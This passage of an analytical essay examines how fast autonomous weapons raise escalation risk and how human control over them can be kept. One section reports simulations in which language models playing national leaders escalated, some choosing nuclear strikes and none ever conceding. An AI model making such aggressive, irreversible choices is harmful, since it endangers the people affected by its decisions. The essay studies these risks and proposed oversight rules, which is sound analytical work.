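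Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt this. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and armed forces want control over their most destructive weapons. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner would give a president more time to think. Horowitz concludes that the evidence so far is too thin to settle the matter.

### How a fast exchange could grow

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, distinguish accidental escalation, in which a malfunction or human error causes an unintended act, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without knowing that it is crossing an opponent's red line. A clash between automated forces could involve both, for example if a false radar track makes one side's system fire and the other side's system responds as its commanders intended.

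Whether the clash then grows depends on how strongly each side replies. As an invented example, suppose each shot draws r shots in return, on average, and commanders need three minutes to notice the exchange and halt it.

| Shots in reply to each shot (r) | Time between rounds | Shots fired in three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 s | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10 s | 5 |
| 1.2 | 60 s | 5 |
| 1.2 | 10 s | 155 |

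When r is below one, the exchange dies out and even very fast systems fire only about five shots in total, so a force that replies cautiously can also reply quickly with little added risk. Speed makes an enormous difference once r is above one, and a force that replies with more than it received is much safer if it is slow.

Ten-second rounds are realistic only at close range or in computer networks. A missile flying at the speed of sound takes nearly five minutes to cover 100 km, which leaves time for someone to make a phone call between rounds. The table also ignores the fact that forces run out of missiles.

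### A two-player game

A simple game shows why two states might both automate even though neither wants the result. Each state chooses to stay at human speed or automate. If both stay at human speed, each gets 0. A state that automates alone gains 3 from being faster but loses 1 to accidents, for a net gain of 2, and its slower rival loses 5. If both automate, neither is faster, and each loses 2 to accidents and escalation. The table lists a state's own result first and its rival's second.

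| | Rival stays at human speed | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at human speed | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| Automate | 2, −5 | −2, −2 |

If its rival stays at human speed, a state gets a payoff of 2 by automating and 0 by not automating. If the rival automates, the state loses 2 by automating and 5 by not automating. Automating is the better choice either way, so both states do it and each gets −2, when both could have had 0 by staying at human speed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

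Now suppose the weapons are less reliable, and a state that automates alone loses 4 to accidents. It ends up with −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by holding back. Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither state gains by abandoning it. Mutual automation also remains stable, because a state that slowed down alone would drop from −2 to −5.

Which of these the two states reach depends on what they expect of each other. If c is the accident cost of automating alone, a state should hold back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will automate is below

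(c − 3) ÷ c.

| Accident cost of automating alone | Result of automating alone | Hold back if the chance that the rival automates is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Never hold back |
| 4 | −1 | 25% |
| 6 | −3 | 50% |
| 9 | −6 | 67% |

With an accident penalty of 4, restraint is the better choice only if a state is more than 75% sure that its rival will also hold back, which is a high level of trust between enemies. In the table, each side gets −2 when both automate. If unreliable weapons lowered that payoff by another 3, to −5, automating would never be the better choice.

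Leaders act on the accident cost they expect, which may be far from the real one. Horowitz describes a common cycle in which people first overrate a new technology, then distrust it after failures, and only later judge it accurately. In the first stage, two governments might believe that accidents cost 1 when they cost 4, and so start a race that honest test results could have prevented. When Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, he was in effect betting that the accident cost c is below 3. In the game, engineers who make a weapon more reliable reduce its mistakes but also remove a reason for restraint.

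The slower state's loss of 5 is just as important. If that state could retaliate however late it reacted, it might lose only 1. With a loss of 4 from accidents, holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. This is essentially Horowitz's argument about second-strike capability. With a loss of only 1 from accidents, however, each state would still like to be the only one to automate.

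### The crash of May 2010

Writers on this subject often cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the market losses at about $1 trillion and says unexpected behaviour by trading algorithms made the crash worse. An automatic safeguard paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds, and its price steadied and began to recover once trading resumed. Regulators later introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a single stock if its price moves too quickly. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) warns of a military equivalent, a "flash war", on battlefields that have no circuit breakers.

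The crash does show that automated systems with different owners can produce a result that none of the owners wanted, before people understand what is happening. It is less comparable to war in how it ended. The Chicago exchange stopped every trader in that contract at the same moment, so nobody lost by stopping. Two armies have no shared exchange to stop them both, so an army that pauses alone becomes the slower player in the game above and risks losing 5. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that there is no way to "call timeout" in war. Governments could agree on limits in advance, but no regulator would enforce them.

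Mistakes in war are also harder to reverse than mistakes in trading. Stock prices recovered after the 2010 flash crash because the companies were worth about as much as they had been that morning, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Nobody can undo a missile strike, and losing a ship gives a government a new reason to fight.

In other respects the comparison with automated trading probably exaggerates the danger. Trading programs interact millions of times a day, while opposing weapons rarely do in peacetime, and shells and missiles take longer to reach their targets than a trade takes to execute. Because encounters between weapons are so rare, armed forces have also had far less practice than financial regulators in finding out what goes wrong.

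### People in command of automated forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes an exploratory war game in which the players' forces included AI and autonomous systems. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation.

The players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve, a motive that the two-player game leaves out. A threat is more believable if it is hard to withdraw, so a government might give up some human control on purpose. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can gain credibility for this reason. The danger is that the opponent may miss the signal or respond with a similar one. RAND's researchers expect machines to be worse than people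 at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

It is hard to say how much of the escalation came from speed. To find out, a second group of players would have to face the same crisis with slower systems, and both groups would have to play it many times. The designers of a game also decide how its machines behave, and if they give the machines quick and unforgiving reactions, quick escalation is to be expected. For another RAND study, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) rewrote the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include autonomous vehicles.

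### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can easily repeat a simulated crisis if language models play the leaders. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, did this with models from 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. In each run, eight copies of one model led eight fictional countries through 14 turns, each representing a day. The copies chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and nobody told them it was a simulation. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

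The table gives the results for the scenario without an opening incident.

| Model | Average escalation score | Nuclear share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 0.20% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 0.21% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 7.1% |

GPT-4-Base lacks the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm, and nobody is likely to deploy it. Of the other models, GPT-3.5 escalated most, and its average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 over the two weeks. All the models tended to build up their armed forces, even when nobody had attacked. But most of the increases in escalation from start to end were not statistically significant.

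Rivera and colleagues never varied the time available, so their study does not directly test the effect of speed. It is evidence of what these models might have done without supervision. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) gave 107 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

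Payne's own simulation addresses time pressure more directly. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Newer models have since overtaken all three. On every turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The scenario set a time limit in 12 games and stated no deadline in the other nine. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

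| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack) with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of the others. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both conditions. A safety test without a deadline would therefore have understated GPT-5.2's tendency to escalate.

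Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change. The number of games is also small. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2's chances of winning, a gap at least as large as 0 wins in 4 games against 6 in 8 would still occur about 6% of the time. The jump in escalation is harder to explain by chance.

The deadlines in Payne's war games limited the number of turns but not the time for thought on each turn, and the models went through the same stages of reasoning in every game. The games therefore do not show what happens when an officer has ten seconds to decide instead of ten minutes. Payne's result is about a leader who sees a last chance to avoid defeat, which is close to what Horowitz fears in a fast conventional war.

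Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had made the move was told it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once.

No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering in any of the 21 games. Real leaders, however, do make concessions. In 1962 the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. A simulation in which no side ever concedes probably overstates how often real crises would escalate.

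The decision also depends on which model is playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, includes a prisoner's dilemma about autonomous weapons much like the one above. Playing a defence minister, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits.

### Possible paths and real odds

A war game can reveal a route to escalation that planners had overlooked, such as the RAND players' use of autonomy settings as signals. It can also disprove a claim that something could never happen. But it cannot show how likely an outcome is in a real crisis, because the game's designers choose the starting point, the options and the chance of an accident. For example, at least one accident occurred in 86% of Payne's games, but that figure mostly reflects the accident rate Payne had programmed.

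Human players also know that nobody will die in a war game, and a language model has no life to lose. Rivera and colleagues cite research by Emery which found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use, perhaps because the players felt the weight of their decisions less. Rivera and colleagues describe their own simulation as a proof of concept.

A better test of speed would have teams of officers play through the same crisis, with half of the games randomly assigned a limit of 30 seconds per move and the other half ten minutes. This would separate the effect of the time limit from the effect of the scenario, though it still wouldn't give the odds of a real war.

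### The case for acting at machine speed

An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief (2026) makes the opposing case. It accepts that people should make most military decisions, but argues that where speed decides the outcome, a side that keeps a person at the "decide" step is limited to human speed, while an opponent that removes the person may be orders of magnitude faster.

That is true of the decision itself but often not of the whole engagement. In the earlier example of a missile 56 km away, a machine that reacted instantly instead of after 10 seconds would intercept it only about 5 seconds sooner, because the interceptor would have further to fly. Against a supersonic missile that appears 20 seconds from the ship, a 10-second delay could determine whether the ship is hit. The argument holds for close-in defence but for few other engagements involving aircraft or missiles.

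The essay's strongest example is cyber defence. According to an industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The tracker projects one minute by 2028. A ten-minute human review takes less than 1% of a day, but it would come too late if attacks followed within a minute, so the case for automatic patching is good and getting better. Defenders can also usually undo a bad patch, which limits the harm from an accident. The essay itself says the rules should treat irreversible actions, such as lethal strikes, differently.

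The paper next argues that there is little point in having the machine if reviewers repeat all of its work, but that if they do not, they cannot tell whether it is right. Under pressure, they then end up approving whatever it proposes, so their review adds delay without adding safety.

The last step is correct, and the reports from Gaza suggest it can happen. But checking is often much quicker than doing the work again. One recent satellite photograph of the Minab school would have shown its wall, without repeating Maven's analysis. A review that catches only a few errors can also be worth a short delay, as the earlier calculation showed. If a review catches nothing, a commander can narrow the system's task or slow it down until people can check its work, which the essay offers as an alternative to admitting that the system is autonomous.

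The essay also argues that responsibility should shift towards the developers, testers and commanders who decide what a system may do, since the person at the console can no longer judge each case. This is reasonable, because an officer with 20 seconds per target should not take all the blame. But holding a developer responsible afterwards does not stop a strike already under way, so it cannot replace the ability to intervene.

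Finally, the essay claims that adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States and will not wait. It offers no evidence that any of them has removed people from lethal decisions, and says only that they may be willing to. In the two-player game, the belief that a rival may automate is enough to start the race. With an accident cost of 4, a state should automate if it thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will, even if the rival had no such plan. Scharre therefore advises governments against talk of an "AI arms race", which may encourage other states to skip tests. This advice would be poor if the rival really were about to automate, so good intelligence about what opponents have fielded is very valuable to both sides of this argument.

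A few writers would extend automation to nuclear retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to keep its deterrent credible. They worried that an attack could arrive before a president had time to respond. But a false engagement would do the most harm when the weapons are nuclear, and a state whose submarines would survive the attack does not need to respond within minutes.

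In September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it strange that an attack would begin with only five, and he did not fully trust the new system. He checked with the ground radar crews, who saw nothing, and reported a malfunction. A modern system could make the same radar check in less than a second, and its designers should include it, but they might not think to program in Petrov's doubts about the system itself.

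## Rules and designs meant to keep fast weapons under control

Most of the remedies that governments, engineers and critics have proposed for fast weapons either make a wrong action less likely, as Petrov's check with the ground radar crews did, or let people stop a weapon without making it more accurate, as an abort switch does. Some remedies use up far more of the decision window than others.

### Directive 3000.09

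The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate without manual control or a person in the loop. An officer who switches on a ship's air defence in the morning can meet the standard for a shot it fires that afternoon.

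The directive also requires testing meant to prevent wrong actions. Engineers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator before continuing. According to an older Congressional Research Service primer, if the weapon's behaviour changes, for example because its software has learned from new data, testers must confirm that it still has its safety features.

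Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. Weapons that protect a crewed ship, vehicle or base from a sudden attack are exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects, not people. Outsiders cannot tell how strict this review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not disclose whether any weapon had gone through it. Before the 2023 revision, some leaders in the department saw the review as a barrier to building such weapons at all, according to Lawfare.

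Testing can delay fielding considerably, though it takes no time away from an engagement. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon errs less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. At ten live trials a day, that takes 300 days. In 30 days they could run 300, enough to show only that the error rate is below about 1%. Hegseth's 30-day target applies to commercial AI models, not whole weapons, but the arithmetic is the same for any part of a weapon replaced every month. Simulation can supply many more trials, as long as the simulated opponent behaves like the real one.

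### The 2026 revision and the pressure for speed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and for rapid adoption. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition sets no time limit, so an officer who stops a gun after its first wrong shot could arguably claim to have controlled it. The order also forbids suppliers to keep any means of disabling a military AI system without the government's approval. This strengthens the chain of command's control over the system relative to the supplier's, but does not help a crew stop the weapon.

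The 90 days ended on 3 September. The public record shows no new version from Hegseth by early December, so the January 2023 text still appears to be current. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that Hegseth's January AI strategy "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. This is doubtful, because the Congressional Research Service treated the requirement as current policy that March, and a president would be unlikely to order an update to a directive that no longer applied.

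A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if a rapid update shortened testing or restricted the judgment of commanders and operators (Gallego, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes them as emphasising human judgment while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy. The rules, which have not been enacted, would also put some of the directive's testing requirements into law and make the Pentagon report incidents to Congress. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that they do not spell out what human judgment involves.

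The Pentagon's strategy still favours speed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in October 2026 that the department's responsible-AI work suffers from staffing problems and unclear roles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommends fixing both. Officials admit that some AI weapons and projects do not closely follow the department's guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

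That month Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders set deadlines for it two months later. All of this concerns how quickly weapons are fielded and has no direct effect on how fast they fire.

### The talks in Geneva

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. Governments are discussing one in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Their expert group met again in March 2026, with a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In September 2025, 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in Geneva, according to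 The Cove, an Australian Army website. Later that year, more than 150 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, while a handful, including the United States and Russia, opposed it.

The best-known proposal on time to intervene comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross. In 2021 the committee recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on targets, area, duration and scale, along with human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". It did not define "timely" in seconds, which is reasonable because no single number would suit both a tank and a drone that circles for hours.

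Negotiators could instead limit how many engagements go ahead before a supervisor can stop the system. In the earlier example, a supervisor who needed 10 seconds let through about 5 engagements by the slower system and about 20 by the faster one. A limit of 2 would rule out both systems unless their designers slowed them down or shortened the supervisor's reaction time.

Verifying any such limit would be hard. An inspector can count launchers, but an army could pass an inspection with a five-second delay in its software and remove the delay the next day. In the two-player game above, a state should hold back only if it trusts its rival to do the same, and a limit that nobody can check would add little to that trust.

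### A five-second minimum

Jacqueline Viteznik's proposal for Americans for Responsible Innovation would require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. The rule would cover decisions to attack people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time is not critical. It would exempt active protection systems and other defences against incoming projectiles. Operational commanders could waive the rule, and they could also raise the minimum where many civilians are present.

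The rule's main attraction is that anyone with the system's log can check compliance, which is impossible with a phrase such as "appropriate levels". The rule could prevent what happens in Viteznik's opening scenario, where an officer on a destroyer immediately approves an attack on a fast boat because the software is 94% confident, without asking what the other 6% contains. A boat moving at 50 knots covers about 130 metres in five seconds, so the wait would make almost no difference. But the boat would cover only about 1.5 km in a full minute, so the officer could take much longer than the minimum unless it was already very close.

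Viteznik derives the five-second minimum from driving studies because research on weapon operators is lacking. Viteznik takes those studies to show that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even minimal awareness and gain little after about 7. The motorway experiment described earlier supports those thresholds only loosely, because judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Viteznik also cites the British Tornado shot down in 2003, and says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The British inquiry estimated about a minute, roughly twelve times the proposed minimum.

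A bigger problem is that the exemption depends on how the system classifies its target. Suppose software had recommended each shot below.

| Case | What the crew or system took the target for | Would the minimum have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | No, exempt |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | No, exempt |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Cruise missiles | No, exempt |
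| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Fighter jet | Yes, but the captain had 3 min 40 s |

In three of the four cases, the mistake that endangered the aircraft would also have switched off the protection. The exemption would be safer if it depended on something harder to get wrong than a label, such as the weapon's range. An automatic gun that reaches 1.5 km could be exempt, while an interceptor that reaches 50 km would need a second source of identification.

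The rule would exempt an incoming missile but not an attacking aircraft. With the 10-second decision window described at the start, if the software takes 1 second to recommend a shot at the aircraft, the ship can fire after 6 seconds, with 4 to spare. If the software takes 6 seconds, the earliest legal shot comes at 11 seconds, which is too late. Designers would therefore want a recommendation within 5 seconds. At three looks per second and D = 0.5, that means 15 looks at the target instead of 18, which raises the error rate from about 0.01% to 0.06%. The reviewer would have to catch more than three-quarters of the errors to offset this increase.

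A five-second wait can therefore endanger the ship without giving an officer enough time to judge the target. By the earlier calculation, if the ship loses its second shot by waiting and a reviewer catches only one in ten harmless tracks, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance that the track is hostile is below 38%. This calculation gives a false engagement the same weight as a hit on the ship. A better reviewer would raise that threshold, but nobody has measured how many wrong recommendations officers catch in five seconds.

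The rule also does little to limit volume. An officer who spent five seconds on each target could approve 5,760 in an eight-hour shift. If ten recommendations arrive together, their five-second delays also end together, so the officer has had an average of half a second for each. The Israeli officers who described spending about 20 seconds per target in Gaza would easily have complied. For buildings, a rule on minimum review time would have to require an officer to spend a set number of minutes on each target.

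Waivers of the senior review also need limits, because commanders will want them most when their crews are most hurried. Under Directive 3000.09, only the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, on grounds of urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous-weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the defence act for fiscal 2026. Commanders in the field could not wait for Washington to approve a five-second waiver, but a waiver could expire after a day and apply only to a named system in a named area.

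### Limits set before the engagement

Commanders can decide in advance where a weapon may fire, for how long, at what kinds of target and how many times. These limits add no delay during an engagement. They give people control while they still have time to think, and they reduce the number of harmless objects the weapon could hit.

Suppose that a system mistakes one in 1,000 harmless aircraft for a missile and that six harmless aircraft enter its sector every hour.

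| Limits | Harmless aircraft exposed per day | Chance of a false engagement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 13% |
| On for 2 hours | 12 | 1.2% |
| Also half the area | 6 | 0.6% |
| Also only targets above 500 knots | 1 | 0.1% |

The last row assumes that one harmless aircraft in six flies that fast. The system is no more accurate in the last row than in the first, yet a false engagement is more than a hundred times less likely. The drawback is that the weapon may be off or facing the wrong way when a real missile arrives, as on the *Stark*, whose gun was on standby.

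A limit on the number of automatic shots helps most when errors come in groups. A broken IFF system may make every returning jet look like a missile, and a limit of two shots would then cap the loss at two jets. A limit could also stop a clash between two automated forces. In the earlier example, each shot drew 1.2 in return, and 155 shots followed within three minutes. If each side could fire only four automatically, the exchange would stop at eight until people on at least one side chose to continue. But an enemy who knows the limit can use up the four shots with decoys before the real attack, a weakness shared by work caps in camera software. The crew would need a quick way to authorise more shots, and under a heavy attack they might do so without checking the targets.

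### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to organise this kind of control around mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation, the desired outcome and the risks they may take, then lets them decide how to achieve it. The commander also assigns roles, sets constraints and monitors progress. Hepworth and colleagues call the version for machines "meaningful human command", and argue that insisting on "control" would hold back more capable machines.

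In practice the idea is close to what Directive 3000.09 already allows, since a person judges the situation and the weapon then acts alone. It suits fast weapons because it moves the human decision to a time when the person has minutes or hours to make it.

The comparison with human subordinates is limited, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines. A lieutenant ordered to defend a harbour will probably not fire on a ferry, even if the orders don't mention it. Software may do so unless someone has turned that part of the commander's intent into a rule or a tested behaviour. Mission command also relies on trust, which depends on competence at the specific task. A commander can get to know a lieutenant over months, but a software update can change every copy of a weapon overnight. Re-testing after each change matters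 even more under mission command, because the commander has given up the chance to correct individual shots.

Meaningful human command addresses only part of the problem of lost control. It does not make a single shot more accurate, and a commander who has delegated well may still have no way to stop a shot already under way. It works best together with numerical limits and an abort switch.

### Runtime assurance

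Engineers can use runtime assurance for software that is too complex to test fully. A complex controller, perhaps a neural network, operates the system, while a much simpler monitor calculates many times a second whether a simple backup action could still prevent an accident. Just before it is too late, the monitor takes over and carries out the backup action. Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor and the backup are safe.

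Take an aircraft in a dive. The monitor should pull it up when

height ≤ sink rate × delay + height lost in the pull-up + safety margin.

In an invented example, an aircraft is sinking at 200 m/s and needs 600 metres to pull up, plus a margin of 50 metres. A monitor with a delay of 0.1 seconds takes over at 670 metres, while a person who needed a full second to react would have to start at 850 metres. Because the faster backup can step in later, it gives the main controller more freedom.

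The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin flight-tested the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2009 and 2010 by deliberately flying an F-16 at the ground. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and gives control back to the pilot. The published design ranks "do no harm" first and "do not impede" second, ahead of avoiding collisions. The Air Force brought the system into service in 2014 and credits it with saving several pilots, including a student who lost consciousness in a dive over Arizona in 2016.

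In that system, the complex controller is a human. AI software took that role in 2023, when it flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a human-piloted jet. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A as the backup. DARPA reported that they never had to take over during the dogfights, which is encouraging about the software but did not test the backup.

A weapon's monitor could check in milliseconds whether the target is inside the permitted area, whether it is in an airliner corridor, whether it has answered an IFF query and how many shots remain. These checks would prevent some wrong actions with almost no delay. They would also enforce a commander's limits even if the main software failed.

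But no simple test shows that an aircraft is hostile. The ground-collision monitor works because mountains are mapped and don't move, and the laws of motion are well known. A weapon's monitor also depends on its sensors. On the *Gettysburg*, a monitor that checked for friendly IFF replies would have found none and allowed the shots. To help, it would have had to test the IFF system itself, for example by checking whether known friendly aircraft were still replying.

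### When the data arrive late

Runtime assurance needs a backup action that is nearly always safe. Pulling up is safe for most aircraft, but a weapon may have no equivalent. If the data link fails and the last information is several seconds old, the system can fire or hold fire. In the table, a shot stops a missile 80% of the time, and a false engagement and a hit on the ship each count as one unit of harm.

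| Situation | Chance that the target is hostile | Expected harm if the ship holds fire | Expected harm if it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship under attack in open sea | 95% | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Unidentified track near a busy air route | 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In the first case, holding fire does four times as much harm as firing, while in the second, firing does about a hundred times as much harm as holding fire. Given these harms, the ship should fire only if the chance that the target is hostile is above 56%. If a false engagement is three times as bad as a hit on the ship, the threshold rises to 79%. No single fallback suits both situations, so the commander has to choose one beforehand and change it when the ship moves or the course of the war changes.

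The choice between firing and holding fire when data are late also affects what an enemy gains from a latency attack. By delaying the data, an enemy can stop a ship from firing if it is set to hold fire, or cause it to shoot down an airliner if it is set to fire. Directive 3000.09 leans towards holding fire, since it requires a weapon that cannot keep within its commander's intended time and area to break off or ask an operator. That is sensible for a drone searching for targets, but asking an operator helps a ship under attack only if somebody can answer in time.

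Designers can ease the dilemma by starting with actions that the crew can reverse. A ship can turn its radar towards the track, release decoys or try another data link while it waits. The crew can also abort some interceptors in flight. If the interceptor takes 10 seconds to reach the target and the abort command takes 2 seconds to work, a crew that fires immediately has 8 more seconds to identify the target, though it may waste a missile. An Army board thought that the officer in the 2003 F/A-18 case had enough evidence to abort the interceptor. Nobody did, so the option helps only if someone is specifically assigned to look for reasons to abort.

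### Three systems compared

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one military system often does not apply to another. Likewise, a remedy for one system often does not apply to another.

| | Vehicle self-protection | Ship air defence | Planned strike on a building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 0.2 seconds | 10 seconds | Hours or days |
| Most likely serious mistake | Hurting people near the vehicle | Shooting at a friendly or civilian aircraft | Bombing a site that has changed |
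| Five-second minimum | Impossible, and exempt | Half the window, but exempt for missiles | Far too short |
| Useful limit in advance | When to switch on, how close infantry may walk | Sector, target speed, number of shots | Number of targets per reviewer |
| Useful automatic check | Will the projectile hit the vehicle? | Is IFF working? | How old is the evidence? |
| Fallback if data are late | Hold fire | Commander's choice | Wait |

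A vehicle's crew would have five seconds to review a shot at a grenade flying at 300 m/s only if the grenade was fired from at least 1,500 metres away. At close range, the crew can exercise control only before the attack. Late data are also a simpler problem here, because once the grenade has hit, a defensive shot can no longer save the vehicle but can still injure someone beside it.

The ship is the hardest case, because even with fast software an officer facing three targets has only 3 seconds for each. Limits on sector and speed mean fewer harmless tracks reach the officer, and an automatic IFF check warns of a fault that nobody would spot in the time available. The commander must still choose between firing early and identifying the target better. That choice can differ between open sea and a busy coast, but only if the system has both settings and the crew has practised with them.

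Checking targets before a planned strike takes little effort compared with the harm an error can cause. At 15 minutes per target, comparing 1,000 targets with recent satellite photographs takes 250 hours. Ten officers on eight-hour shifts could finish in just over three days, before the campaign begins. Software could shorten this by putting the targets with the oldest evidence first. At Minab, such a check would very probably have revealed the school's wall.

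The rules are weakest for this third system. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so software such as Maven, which recommends targets but fires nothing, arguably falls outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, the directive's testing requirements would apply to the software and to the people who use it. Testers could then plant outdated records in a practice target list and count how many went undetected.
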